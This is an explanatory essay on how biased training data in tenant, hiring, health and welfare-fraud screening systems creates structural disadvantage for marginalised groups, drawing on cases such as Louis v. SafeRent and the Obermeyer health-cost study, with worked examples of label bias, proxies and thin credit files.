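# How bias in training data becomes systemic disadvantage for marginalised groups when automated systems operate at scale

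## What automated screening does, and what makes disadvantage structural

Automated screening uses software to score or rank people so that an institution can decide whom to accept, reject or investigate without studying every case. Employers, lenders, landlords, hospitals and welfare agencies use it. The software usually learns from records of earlier cases, so unequal treatment that shaped those records can also shape the scores. When many institutions act on such scores, a marginalised group can face lasting disadvantage. Marginalised groups here are those whose members have worse access to work, credit, housing, care or public services because of how others have treated the group, for example on the basis of race, class, disability, age or migration status.

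### One rental application, and the parts of a screening system

In May 2021 Mary Louis, a Black woman in her fifties from Malden, Massachusetts, applied for an apartment at the Granada Highlands complex. She had a housing voucher, a public subsidy that would have covered about 69% of her rent. Her landlord of 17 years recommended her, and her cosigner had a high credit score, according to the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *AI + Tenant Screening*. She learned by email that a "third-party service" had denied her tenancy, Insurance Journal (2024) reported. The service, SafeRent, scores rental applicants and had given her a 324. Its 11-page report did not explain how it had calculated the score, according to The Guardian's *She didn’t get an apartment because of an AI-generated score* (2024).

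Louis and another voucher holder, Monica Douglas, sued. In their complaint, published by the National Consumer Law Center (2022), they alleged that Louis lost the apartment solely because of her score, and that SafeRent had built the score from debts unrelated to any tenancy. The National Consumer Law Center said when the suit began that the score also left out her voucher. SafeRent later settled for up to $2.275 million and agreed to change its practices for at least five years, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Louis v. SafeRent Solutions, LLC*. SafeRent admitted no fault, so the claims remain allegations.

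According to the National Consumer Law Center, a tenant-screening report typically combines eviction filings, criminal records and credit history, and the landlord sometimes sees only the final score or recommendation. The process that turns data into a score is easier to follow in a hiring system that outside researchers have examined. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analyses data from pymetrics, a company that had applicants play online games and told employers whom to consider.

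The past records in that system were stored results from the games. For each job, pymetrics compared the results of at least 50 people already employed in the role with those of random profiles from its database. The label, which is the recorded outcome a model learns to predict, was whether a result came from a current employee or a random profile. A lender's label might be "repaid", and a hospital's might be "cost of care". The features were measurements from the games, meant to capture traits such as risk-taking, processing speed and altruism. Training produced a model, in effect a formula that weighs the features to distinguish the employees' results from the random ones. Given a new applicant's results, the model returned a score between 0 and 1. Following pymetrics's own practice, the researchers counted applicants as "recommended" if they scored above 0.5.

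Two of these parts, the label and the cut-off, involve more human choice than they seem to. The employer picked the employees who served as examples, so the model learned to find people who play the games like them, which isn't quite the same as finding people who would do the job well. If past hiring was unequal, the label can inherit that inequality, a problem usually called label bias. The cut-off is also a choice, and some of pymetrics's clients used three colours or five tiers instead of a plain yes or no.

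The last part is the decision, where responsibility becomes unclear. Employers made the final choice among pymetrics applicants, but the average position drew 2,404 applications, and the models did not recommend 41.8% of applications. Bommasani and colleagues treat "not recommended" as a rejection, since no hiring manager could read that many files. SafeRent also left the final decision to landlords, but the email to Louis attributed the refusal to the service. Fortune (2024) reported that her lawyers and the US Justice Department argued that the company could still be held responsible for its algorithm's role in access to housing, and that the judge declined to dismiss those claims.

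### How widely institutions use screening

Estimates of how many employers use automated hiring tools differ widely. Bommasani and colleagues cite an estimate that over 90% of US employers use algorithms to screen or rank applicants. SHRM, the American association of human-resources professionals, surveyed 1,908 of them in December 2025 and found that only 27% of organisations used AI for recruiting. Even that share includes organisations that use it to write job advertisements and schedule interviews, as SHRM explains elsewhere. The two figures most likely differ because they count different things, since an old keyword filter is a hiring algorithm but few personnel managers would call it AI. Employer size also matters. In the survey, 60% of the largest organisations used AI somewhere in their personnel work, compared with 33% of small ones, and the largest employers each handle far more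 applications.

Adoption is better measured in health care. ONC, the US government's office for health information technology, used an American Hospital Association survey and found that 71% of hospitals ran predictive models inside their patient-record systems in 2024, up from 66% a year earlier. About half of the hospitals responded. The share was 86% among hospitals that belong to a larger system and 37% among independent ones. Most hospitals with such models used them to predict how inpatients would fare and to identify high-risk outpatients for follow-up. Outpatients with low risk scores don't get a follow-up call, even though nobody has refused them care.

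The advocacy group TechEquity (2025) surveyed 400 Californian landlords and found that 57.5% had received tenant screening reports with an AI-generated score or recommendation. Lenders have relied on credit scores for decades, and the reports landlords buy include the same credit histories.

The people affected are hardest to count in welfare. The Nation's *We All Hate AI* lists disability benefits, fraud detection in food aid and predictions of child neglect among the American uses. The most widely circulated figure comes from TechTonic Justice's *Inescapable AI*, which states that 92 million low-income people in the United States have some basic part of life decided by AI. The report defines AI broadly and counts everyone with an income below twice the federal poverty line. The figure therefore measures how many people such systems can reach, not how many they have refused, rightly or wrongly.

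### A biased record, a biased model and structural discrimination

People use "bias" for several problems that need separate names.

A biased record misstates something about a person. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights reports that researchers have found hundreds of federal lawsuits in which tenant-screening systems matched an applicant to someone else's evictions, debts or criminal history because their names were similar. Correcting the file fixes that error, at least for that applicant.

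A biased model gives members of one group worse scores than their real prospects justify, and it can do this even when every record is correct. Louis's debts may have been accurately reported. She said the fault was that the score left out her voucher, through which a public agency would have paid more than two-thirds of the rent. If voucher holders as a group pay reliably and the model doesn't account for their vouchers, it will underrate all of them, and correcting individual files won't help.

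Structural discrimination is disadvantage that many institutions and rules produce together, whether or not any decision maker intends it or any single model is biased. In 2022 the median white household in the United States had about $285,000 in net wealth and the median Black household $45,000. *AI in the Racial Wealth Gap*, from the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, attributes this gap to long exclusion in housing, lending and employment. Families with less wealth borrow more to get through a bad month and miss more payments. A landlord who consults credit history is therefore using a record shaped by exclusion the landlord didn't cause, and a refusal makes it harder for the applicant to get ahead.

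A biased record grows into structural discrimination only if five things happen in sequence. First, the errors must fall more heavily on one group. Evenly spread errors still hurt the people they affect, but a model trained on thousands of cases will find no group pattern in them. Second, the model must learn the pattern, either from a skewed label or through a proxy, which is a feature that reveals group membership even when the group isn't recorded. Third, someone must act on the model's score. Fourth, other institutions must refuse the same people, because an applicant rejected by only one landlord can rent from another. Fifth, the refusals must affect later records or people's circumstances, or the disadvantage would fade as the bad data aged.

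Louis's case meets some of these conditions but fails another. She lost an apartment because of her score, but her son found her another on Facebook Marketplace for $200 more. The loss was real, but she was far from shut out of the market. Her case alone can't establish that a whole group is worse off. That requires rates across many applicants and more than one institution.

Advocates expect the conditions to hold more often once software takes over, because it reaches more people. As a writer in Common Dreams argues, a prejudiced landlord or caseworker can harm only the people who come before them, perhaps a few hundred, whereas an algorithm applies the same policy to everyone it scores. The argument is sound but incomplete, because a correction to a widely used model also reaches everyone at once. An investigator can also rerun a model on old applications, which nobody can do with a landlord.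 Despite its warnings, *AI in the Racial Wealth Gap* accepts that well-governed systems could narrow the gap.

### Selection rates and the four-fifths rule

Comparisons between groups usually start from the selection rate, the share of a group's applicants who are accepted. Dividing that rate by the highest selection rate of any group gives the impact ratio. Suppose an employer accepts 60 of 100 applicants from one group and 45 of 100 from another. The selection rates are 0.60 and 0.45, and the second group's impact ratio is 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75.

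The four-fifths rule comes from guidelines that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (1978), the US agency for job discrimination, issued jointly with other federal bodies. Under the rule, a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.8, generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. The employer in the example has a ratio of 0.75, which is below that threshold. The Labor Department calls such a ratio an "initial indicator", which is a reasonable description.

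Small samples can produce low ratios by chance, so researchers and regulators also check whether the gap is statistically significant. Bommasani and colleagues use a standard test, which pools the two groups to get an overall acceptance rate p, here 105 of 200, or 0.525. It then divides the difference between the selection rates, 0.15, by √(p(1 − p)(1/100 + 1/100)), or about 0.071, to get 2.12. A result of 1.96 or more counts as significant, meaning that chance alone would produce so large a gap less than one time in twenty. With 40 applicants in each group and the same rates (24 accepted against 18), the ratio is still 0.75 but the test gives only 1.34, and the employer could plausibly attribute the gap to chance. As researchers apply the term to hiring data, adverse impact requires both a ratio below 0.8 and a significant difference.

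The threshold can also miss real disparities. An employer who accepts 600 of 1,000 applicants from one group and 500 of 1,000 from another has a ratio of 0.83 and passes, although the test gives about 4.5, which is too large to attribute to chance. Under the guidelines, a difference that passes the threshold may still amount to adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant. The ratio also obscures differences in rejection rates when a process accepts nearly everyone. If 99 of 100 applicants are accepted from one group and 90 of 100 from another, the ratio is 0.91, but the second group is rejected ten times as often.

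The guidelines have two limits that matter for automated systems. First, agencies normally look at the whole selection process for a job, and if the final result shows no adverse impact, they usually leave the separate stages alone, including any screening algorithm. Second, the guidelines cover race, sex and ethnic group but not age, disability or class, so they provide no measure of adverse impact for several marginalised groups.

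### Intent and effect

An impact ratio measures results, not motive. American law distinguishes intentional discrimination, which means treating someone worse because of race, sex or another protected trait, from disparate impact, which means that a neutral-looking practice disadvantages one group more than others without sufficient justification.

The Supreme Court accepted the second idea for employment in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). The company required a high-school diploma or a pass in a general intelligence test. Both requirements disproportionately excluded Black workers, and neither had much to do with job performance. Lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court held that the law also covered practices "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation". Such a claim now has three steps. The worker first shows that a particular practice causes the disparity.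 The employer can then defend the practice as job-related and necessary to the business. The worker can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative with less impact. This doctrine is under heavy pressure. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) declared the 1978 guidelines unconstitutional, and the commission has moved to withdraw them, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, though the impact ratio can still be calculated in the same way without them.

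Louis and Douglas brought a disparate-impact claim under the Fair Housing Act. According to the Justice Department's *Louis et al. v. SafeRent et al. (D. Mass.)*, they alleged that the scores unlawfully disadvantaged Black and Hispanic renters because of the factors the algorithm relied on. They did not have to show that anyone at SafeRent intended to harm those renters, which makes this kind of claim suitable for software, since software has no motives. But a disparate-impact claim concerns a particular practice, and structural discrimination can build up from many practices that would each pass the test on their own.

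A skewed record starts to become a lasting disadvantage when past unequal treatment enters the labels and features a system learns from. Thin credit files, which have too few or too old entries to provide much information about a person, add to the problem, as do accurate predictions of unequal circumstances. Cut-offs and successive screening stages then enlarge small differences in scores, and human decision makers follow or overrule the result. Many employers can repeat the same result if they share a vendor or language model. One institution's records become another's inputs, and the decisions shape the data from which later systems learn. Law, oversight and remedies apply to this whole process.

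## How past unequal treatment enters the labels and features

Past unequal treatment can reach a model through label bias, as when managers have marked down good workers from one group; through proxies, such as a postcode or a college; and through underrepresentation, when the data contain too few members of a group for the model to learn what predicts success among them. When researchers compared the three directly, underrepresentation did the least damage, though it gets much of the attention.

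### An early account from law and computer science

Barocas and Selbst explained these mechanisms to lawyers in *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2014), which they revised until 2016. They went through the steps of building a model and looked for places where discrimination could enter without anyone intending it. *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas* (2015), prepared for the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, applies this account to hiring.

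Bias can enter when an organisation defines what a system should predict. An employer wants "good" employees, but software can predict only something measurable, and each way of measuring "good" may favour different people. Bias can also enter through the labels in the training data, which is called label bias. If an employer has consistently rejected graduates of women's colleges or historically Black colleges, a model trained on those decisions will learn to reject them too. If supervisors have rated disabled workers below colleagues who performed equally well, the model will learn from those ratings as if they were accurate.

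Underrepresentation can bias a model even when every record is correct. Barocas and Selbst describe a firm with a few older employees who excel at a job but hold different credentials from the many younger ones who also do well. A model trained on that workforce will mostly learn to value the younger employees' credentials. Features can also contain too little detail. A university's reputation may be a poor guide to an applicant's skill, and an employer who relies on it will misjudge more people from groups that seldom attend famous universities. Better information exists but costs money to collect.

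Barocas and Selbst take their example of a proxy from Evolv, a company that predicted which employees would soon quit. Evolv found that the distance between home and work was one of the best predictors. Because American neighbourhoods are racially segregated, distance could also indicate race, so Evolv stopped using it, though other firms continued to. Barocas and Selbst saw no obvious rule for deciding when a feature reveals too much about a group, or when it is useful enough to keep anyway.

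According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, a staff member named Franglen at St George's, a London medical school, finished a program in 1979 to do the first sorting of applicants. In a trial that year, it agreed with the human selection panel 90 to 95% of the time, and by 1982 it screened every initial application. Some staff later noticed that its rules took account of an applicant's name and place of birth. Franglen replied that the rules came from data on earlier admissions. They did, so the high agreement showed only that the program copied the panel's choices well, including any unfairness in them.

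### How a proxy turns a labelling error into a rejection

Biased labels can make equally qualified groups look unequal in training data. Suppose that half the people in each of two groups, A and B, are qualified. Past managers judged group A correctly but recorded a fifth of group B's qualified people as failures. Of every 100 people in B, 50 were qualified, but the managers recorded only 40 successes. The data therefore show a success rate of 50% for A and 40% for B.

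To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose a model trained on those records has no information about skill, only a feature that perfectly reveals each person's group. The model learns the two recorded rates and scores everyone in A at 50% and everyone in B at 40%. An employer who sets the cut-off at 42% accepts all of A and rejects all of B, including the half of B who are qualified.

Without the proxy, the model can't distinguish the groups, so it gives everyone the average score, 45%, and the same cut-off rejects nobody. The managers' error is still in the data, but it now lowers all the scores equally, from the true 50% to 45%.

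Most real proxies are imperfect. Suppose a person's neighbourhood indicates the correct group 90% of the time. People whose neighbourhood points to A get a score of 0.9 × 50% + 0.1 × 40% = 49%, and people whose neighbourhood points to B get 41%. The 42% cut-off rejects 90% of group B and 10% of group A. If the neighbourhood indicates the correct group only 70% of the time, the scores are 47% and 43%, and everyone passes.

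In each version, the gap between the scores is the gap in the labels multiplied by how strongly the feature reveals the group. With the 90% proxy, the chance that a person belongs to A is 0.9 for one kind of neighbourhood and 0.1 for the other, a difference of 0.8. The label gap is 10 points, so the score gap is 8. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, proved a general version of this rule for models that score men and women:

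bias in the scores = bias with correct labels + (average label error for men − average label error for women) × (how far the features reveal gender)

They measure the last term by writing two versions of the same application, one that appears to come from a man and one from a woman, and comparing the model's estimates of the probability that the applicant is a man. The rule holds exactly only if the label error depends on group alone and the model estimates the biased label perfectly. Still, it explains why the same bad records can do much more harm in one system than in another.

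### Health costs as a stand-in for need

The best-documented case of label bias comes from American health care. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined a commercial algorithm that health systems used to find patients with complex needs, who could then join a programme with dedicated nurses and extra appointments. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers applied tools of this kind to about 200 million people in the United States each year. Outside researchers rarely get this much access to a commercial system, but this team had the algorithm's inputs, its scores and data on the patients' later health.

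"Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations" covered 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients for a care management programme if their risk scores were above the 97th percentile. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their own doctors, who considered whether to enrol them.

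Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score, though equal scores should have meant equal need. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and white patients 3.8, a difference of about 26%. Tests and measurements also showed that Black patients had higher blood pressure, worse-controlled diabetes, and more severe kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score.

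The algorithm did not use race as an input. The bias came from the label, because the developer had trained the algorithm to predict each patient's total medical costs in the following year. It predicted these costs well for both Black and white patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. In the top 5%, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. A developer who checked only whether the scores were calibrated for cost, meaning that patients with the same score had about the same later costs whatever their race, would have found little wrong.

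Cost and illness diverged because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. The system spent less on surgery and specialists for Black patients, and more on emergency visits and dialysis. Everyone in the study had insurance, so lack of coverage can't explain the gap. The researchers point to difficulty with transport and with taking time away from work or children, mistrust of doctors, and doctors' own attitudes. They cite an experiment in which Black patients accepted more preventive care when randomly assigned a Black doctor.

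The bills were accurate, but they were a biased measure of need. The algorithm could reproduce that bias without inferring anyone's race, because its inputs included the previous year's costs, which had presumably been low for the same reasons as the next year's.

The study estimates two different effects of using a better measure. The larger estimate comes from a simulation in which Obermeyer and colleagues replaced healthier white patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients in the selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%. The difference shows how far the original selection was from one based on illness, but a real system can't swap patients after learning how ill they turned out to be.

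For the second estimate, the researchers trained new models on the same kind of data, again without race, and changed only the label. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost, 21.0% when it predicted avoidable costs from emergency visits and hospital stays, and 26.7% when it predicted active chronic conditions. This estimate is the better guide to what a new label can achieve, and the loss of accuracy was modest. The group selected by the total-cost model accounted for 16.5% of all costs and 10.5% of all active chronic conditions. The group selected by the chronic-conditions model accounted for 12.1% of costs and 14.8% of conditions.

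Even the illness label may understate need among people who see doctors less often, because it counts only conditions that a doctor has recorded.

Doctors' judgement did little to correct the scores. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that chose at random among people with similar scores.

The researchers then contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 insured patients across the country. By its count, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Together they tried a label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. They continued to work together, unpaid, aiming to include the improvement in a later version. The 84% reduction comes from a trial on the company's data, so it does not measure how many more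 Black patients received care. The researchers also offered other organisations free help in removing bias from health algorithms, according to *Research Insights*, published by NIHCM, the foundation that had funded the study.

### Which mechanism does the most damage

Comparing the mechanisms in general requires evidence from more than one health algorithm. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) tested them on seven datasets that fairness researchers often use. Five contain tables of information about people or communities, and two contain medical images. They used one dataset twice, with different groups, for a total of eight comparisons.

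The researchers created underrepresentation by removing 20%, 80% or all of the disadvantaged group's records before training, and label bias by changing the same shares of that group's positive labels to negative. They tested each model on unaltered records and repeated every experiment ten times. Their main measure was the gap between the groups' true positive rates. A group's true positive rate is the share of its members with the positive outcome, such as repaying a loan, whom the model correctly identifies. A gap of 0.10 means that the model misses ten more of every 100 such people in the disadvantaged group than in the other group.

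The researchers also measured proxies by training a second model to predict group membership from the other features. They scored its predictions by AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

| Predicted outcome and groups compared | Proxy strength (AUC) | Gap, data unchanged | Gap, whole group removed | Gap, a fifth of positive labels flipped | Gap, all positive labels flipped |
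|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disease on chest X-rays, women and men | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.48 |
| High income, unmarried and married people | 0.99 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.63 |
| Low violent crime, communities by ethnicity | 0.98 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.67 |
| High income, women and men | 0.93 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.55 |
| Skin conditions, dark and light skin | 0.89 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
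| Good credit, people up to 25 and older people | 0.79 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| No reoffending, Black and white defendants | 0.69 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Employment, white people and others | 0.68 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

Removing 80% of the disadvantaged group from the training data did not change any of the eight gaps by a statistically significant amount. Removing the whole group significantly widened the gap for women in the income data and the X-rays, and narrowed it for unmarried people. The effects were probably small because the features in most of these datasets predict the outcome in much the same way for both groups, so a model trained on one works tolerably on the other. The older workers in Barocas and Selbst's example would be an exception. Having too few people from a group in the data is also a separate problem from having too little information about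 each person, as with thin credit files.

Label bias had a much larger effect. Flipping a fifth of the positive labels, the same error the managers made in the worked example, significantly widened four of the eight gaps, and flipping all the positive labels significantly widened six. For women in the income data, flipping a fifth did as much damage as removing every woman from the training set.

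The two gaps that did not widen significantly were in the datasets with the weakest proxies. There the model could not easily identify the people to whom the false labels applied, so it also became worse at identifying deserving people in the advantaged group. The same happened in the worked example, where removing the proxy lowered everyone's score to 45%. When Ceccon and colleagues removed the features most closely associated with the group, one at a time, label bias did less damage with each removal.

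Ceccon and colleagues also conclude that when labels are even mildly biased, it may be better to leave the disadvantaged group out of the training data. When a fifth of the group's positive labels were flipped, removing the group reduced the gap in six of eight comparisons, but in five of those six, the reduction was smaller than the variation between repeated runs. The evidence is much better for a weaker claim, that adding more people with biased labels does little to help them. Ceccon and colleagues warn against using their results as an excuse to neglect inclusion. They suggest saving scarce, carefully checked records for testing models, where those records are more useful.

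The experiments have limits. The researchers created the errors by flipping labels without regard to a person's other features, whereas real managers may be hardest on particular kinds of applicants. They compared only two groups at a time. They also called the test records "unbiased" only in the sense that they had not altered them. In the reoffending data, for example, the recorded outcomes depend partly on whom the police arrest, so the test can't reveal errors already in the original records.

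The same difficulty is worse for an employer or agency, because its training and test records usually come from the same source. In the worked example, the managers' records would show that 40% of group B had succeeded, as the model predicted. The model would look accurate because the test records contained the same mistake by the managers as the training records.

### Fraud labels from past investigations

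Welfare fraud is even harder to label, because an agency normally discovers fraud only when it investigates someone. From 2017 to 2021, the Dutch city of Rotterdam used a model to score its welfare recipients for fraud risk and investigated those with the highest scores. The model learned from earlier investigations, with their findings as the labels.

Findings of dishonesty depend on the investigators as well as on the people they investigate. If caseworkers treat the same late form as a mistake in one household and a breach of the rules in another, the labels will make the second household's group look less honest. Their choice of whom to investigate also affects the labels, in a direction that depends on which cases the agency uses for training. If the agency labels everyone it has not investigated as honest, extra scrutiny makes a group look less honest. If it trains only on investigated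 cases, a group that caseworkers investigate on weak suspicion may look more honest, because a larger share of those investigations find nothing.

Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, and the magazine WIRED obtained the model Rotterdam used to predict benefit fraud, along with its training data, and reconstructed the system. They found that being a parent, a woman, young or not fluent in Dutch raised a person's risk score. *Rotterdam Risk Score* notes that language skill can be a proxy for ethnicity. The reporters concluded that the system discriminated by ethnicity and gender and was inaccurate. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Inside a Fraud Prediction Algorithm*, the city had automatically put thousands of people with high scores under investigation since 2018, and hundreds lost their benefits.

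The reconstruction is strong evidence of how the model scored people, but weaker evidence of why. To show that biased investigations produced the pattern, researchers would need to know how often people in each group break the rules, including people nobody investigated. Rotterdam paused the system in 2021 after outside auditors found that some of its data risked producing biased results and that residents couldn't tell whether it had flagged them.

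Outsiders can rarely examine labels. The reporters had asked governments across Europe for similar material, and only Rotterdam handed over its model, after a year of negotiation. They received the training data only because officials had unknowingly left it in the source code of some charts, according to The Markup's *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* (2023).

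### Why deleting race or sex does not solve the problem

Removing race, sex and similar characteristics from the inputs, which computer scientists call "fairness through unawareness", can still leave large gaps between groups. Such gaps appeared in the health algorithm, which excluded race, and in the models that Ceccon and colleagues trained, each of which excluded the group characteristic it was tested for.

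The admissions experiment by Isley and colleagues shows how much information about gender can remain in application documents. They used 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy, each with a résumé, essays, transcripts and recommendation letters. Admissions officers had scored the applications from 4 to 20. The researchers left out the gender field and converted the documents into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's content. A model could still tell men from women with an AUC of 99.6%. When the researchers changed names, pronouns and other cues so that a woman's application appeared to come from a man, the estimated probability that the applicant was a man rose by 0.91.

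They then added an artificial advantage for men to the admissions scores. By their formula, raising men's scores by one point and lowering women's by one creates a two-point gap in the labels, of which the model reproduces about 1.8 points. Isley and colleagues found that editing out gendered words, though sound in theory, often leaves traces of gender behind. They propose scoring applications against criteria written by experts, which is one of several ways to repair biased labels.

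Isley and colleagues' results suggest that missing information can also bias a model, even when the past decisions it learns from were unbiased. Their model, trained on the original scores with no added bias, slightly favoured applications that appeared to come from women. The real admissions decisions seem not to have favoured either sex, since models with fuller information showed almost no bias. The embeddings had probably missed something relevant that was more common among women, so the model used gender as a stand-in. Isley and colleagues suggest that missing information could also explain why an internal hiring algorithm at Amazon penalised résumés containing the word "women's", which many people took as proof of biased hiring records.

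The law professors Prince and Schwarcz (2020) define proxy discrimination as the use of a neutral-looking feature that is valuable to the user partly because it disadvantages a protected group. A firm could once deliberately exclude Black customers by postcode. A model does something similar without anyone's intent whenever group membership helps to predict the outcome. If developers remove group membership from the data, the model relies on the next most informative features instead. Removing those features as well can help. When Ceccon and colleagues removed the feature most closely tied to marital status, the gap between married and unmarried people fell sharply. In the employment data, where proxies were weak, the same step did almost nothing. Developers who keep removing features will also lose information that has legitimate uses, as Evolv did when it gave up one of its best predictors.

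Proxies are stronger in some datasets than in others. Cheng's *How Redundant are Redundant Encodings?* reports that extra information from electronic health records added little to estimates of patients' race and ethnicity, which remained noisy. This suggests that a large dataset does not always reveal everyone's race. Developers can measure how much a particular set of features reveals, as Ceccon and colleagues did, provided they know which groups people belong to.

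An employer who knew that managers had wrongly failed a fifth of group B's qualified people could divide B's recorded qualification rate of 40% by 0.8 to recover the true rate of 50%. If group membership had been deleted from the records, the employer could neither make this correction nor notice that B's selection rate had fallen to zero. *Algorithmic Discrimination Is an Information Problem*, by Cofone, points out that American law makes correction harder, because a firm must ignore race and sex to avoid treating people differently on those grounds, but must consider them to avoid a disparate impact. Cofone proposes altering the training data before a model learns from it, since blocking information about a group will rarely protect its members.

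## Thin credit files and accurate predictions of unequal circumstances

Correcting false labels helps only where the records are wrong. An accurate credit file can still put someone at a disadvantage if it contains too little information for a lender to recognise a reliable borrower, or if it shows missed payments that resulted from unequal circumstances. Better data would help the borrower with a thin file, but it might only confirm the lender's doubts about the one who missed payments.

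Credit scoring can help separate the effects of thin credit files from accurate predictions of unequal circumstances, because researchers have linked the scores of millions of Americans to their later payments. The results matter beyond lending because landlords and some employers also consult credit files. A credit bureau collects reports on people's accounts, debts and late payments, and a scoring company turns each file into a number, often between 300 and 850. A higher number means a lower predicted risk of falling seriously behind on payments, usually by 90 days or more. A student whose only entry is a new credit card has a thin file, and an immigrant usually arrives with no file because American bureaus generally don't have access to foreign credit histories.

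### How missing information changes a lender's estimate

A lender who knows little about an applicant has to fall back on what applicants are like in general. Suppose that each applicant has a true quality as a borrower, and that the lender sees only a signal, such as a credit score, which equals the quality plus random error, or noise. If both follow a bell curve, the lender's best estimate is:

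estimate = mean + k × (signal − mean), where k = quality variance / (quality variance + noise variance)

The mean is the average quality in the applicant's group, and variance measures how widely a quantity spreads around its average. With no noise, k is 1 and the lender relies entirely on the signal. As noise grows, k falls towards 0 and every estimate moves closer to the mean.

Suppose two groups of borrowers, A and B, both have a mean quality of 0 and a variance of 1. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 in group A and 1.1 in group B, so its variance is 0.25 in A and 1.21 in B. Then k is 1 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.80 for A and 1 / (1 + 1.21) = 0.45 for B. If the lender approves everyone with an estimate above 0.5, an applicant from A needs a signal of about 0.63 and an applicant from B needs 1.1. About 29% of A and 23% of B get a loan, although a lender with perfect information would approve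 31% of each.

The difference is larger for reliable borrowers. An applicant whose true quality is 1 has a 77% chance of approval in group A and a 46% chance in group B. Noise also helps some people whom a fully informed lender would refuse. An applicant of average quality has an 11% chance of approval in A and a 16% chance in B.

Noise can also raise a group's approval rate. If the lender sets the bar below the mean, at −0.5, it approves 71% of A and 77% of B. At that bar the lender refuses only applicants it has evidence against, and a noisy signal rarely provides evidence that the lender can trust. Thin files therefore lower a group's approval rate when lenders are selective, and can raise it when lenders approve most applicants.

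A thin file hurts a good borrower more if their group has a higher average risk. With noise of 1.1, a signal of 1 gives an estimate of 0.45 if the group's mean is 0, but only 0.18 if the mean is −0.5. American lenders may not use race to choose the mean, but they can still be cautious about thin files, which has a similar effect if one group has more of them.

### How much less scores reveal about some applicants

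In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) measured this problem among US mortgage applicants. They linked a panel of 50 million anonymised credit files, covering 2009 to 2017, to property records and marketing data. They inferred race and ethnicity from names and addresses, and grouped all minorities together. Their low-income group was the poorest quarter of the sample, according to the credit bureau's income estimates.

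A lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, so a test on approved borrowers alone can mislead. Blattner and Nelson addressed this by checking whether each applicant, approved or not, fell at least 90 days behind on a credit card, car loan or home-equity loan in the following two years. These defaults predicted mortgage default well among the people who did get a mortgage.

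They then calculated the AUC of VantageScore 3.0, a widely used credit score. AUC measures how well the score separates people who stay current from people who default. It was 7% lower for minority applicants than for others, and 9% lower for low-income applicants than for better-off ones. The scores were still informative about both groups, but lenders who relied on them made more mistakes with these applicants.

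Blattner and Nelson tested whether better models would narrow the gap in accuracy. They trained several, from a simple statistical formula to modern machine learning, on up to 219 features from the files of 364,979 applicants. They first trained a separate model for each group, in case the warning signs of default differed, and then gave the smaller group's records more weight, in case the larger group had dominated the training. Neither change narrowed the gap much. The same features predicted default in much the same way for both groups, so a separate model for minority applicants added little. Ceccon and colleagues similarly found that removing most of a group's records rarely made their models worse for that group.

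Differences in the contents of credit files accounted for roughly half of the gap in accuracy. The score's AUC was 0.72 for people with one or two accounts, compared with 0.85 for people with 10 to 14, and minority applicants were about twice as likely as other applicants to have only one or two. Past defaults also made a file less informative. The AUC was 0.82 for people with clean records and 0.72 for people who had once fallen 90 days behind, and minority applicants were again about twice as likely to have done so.

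The other half came mostly from people with clean files, which give the score no earlier default to base a prediction on. Blattner and Nelson suspected that minority and low-income borrowers might owe money to payday lenders, who don't report to the main bureaus, but adding payday-loan records didn't help. In a draft from the following month, they attribute this remainder to defaults that are inherently harder to predict, for example because some people's incomes are more exposed to recessions. Credit bureaus can't fix that by collecting more data.

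### What equally precise scores would change

To measure the effect of the noise, Blattner and Nelson modelled a mortgage lender who weighs two signals, the credit score and everything else in the application. The model required an estimate of how risky borrowers at the edge of approval were, so they used the Community Reinvestment Act, under which regulators periodically examine whether banks lend in poorer areas. Banks make more loans there shortly before an exam, and the default rate on the extra loans shows how risky those marginal borrowers are. The rate was 6.9% for minority borrowers and 6.3% for others, which gives no sign that lenders were holding minority applicants to a stricter standard of risk.

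The standard deviation of the noise in credit scores was 2.2 times as high for minority applicants as for others, the same ratio as in the worked example. Lenders approved about 35% of minority applicants and more than 50% of other applicants. When Blattner and Nelson made minority applicants' scores as precise as everyone else's in the model, the minority approval rate rose by 8 percentage points, which closed about half the gap. Nearly half of that gain came from lenders approving good risks they would otherwise have refused.

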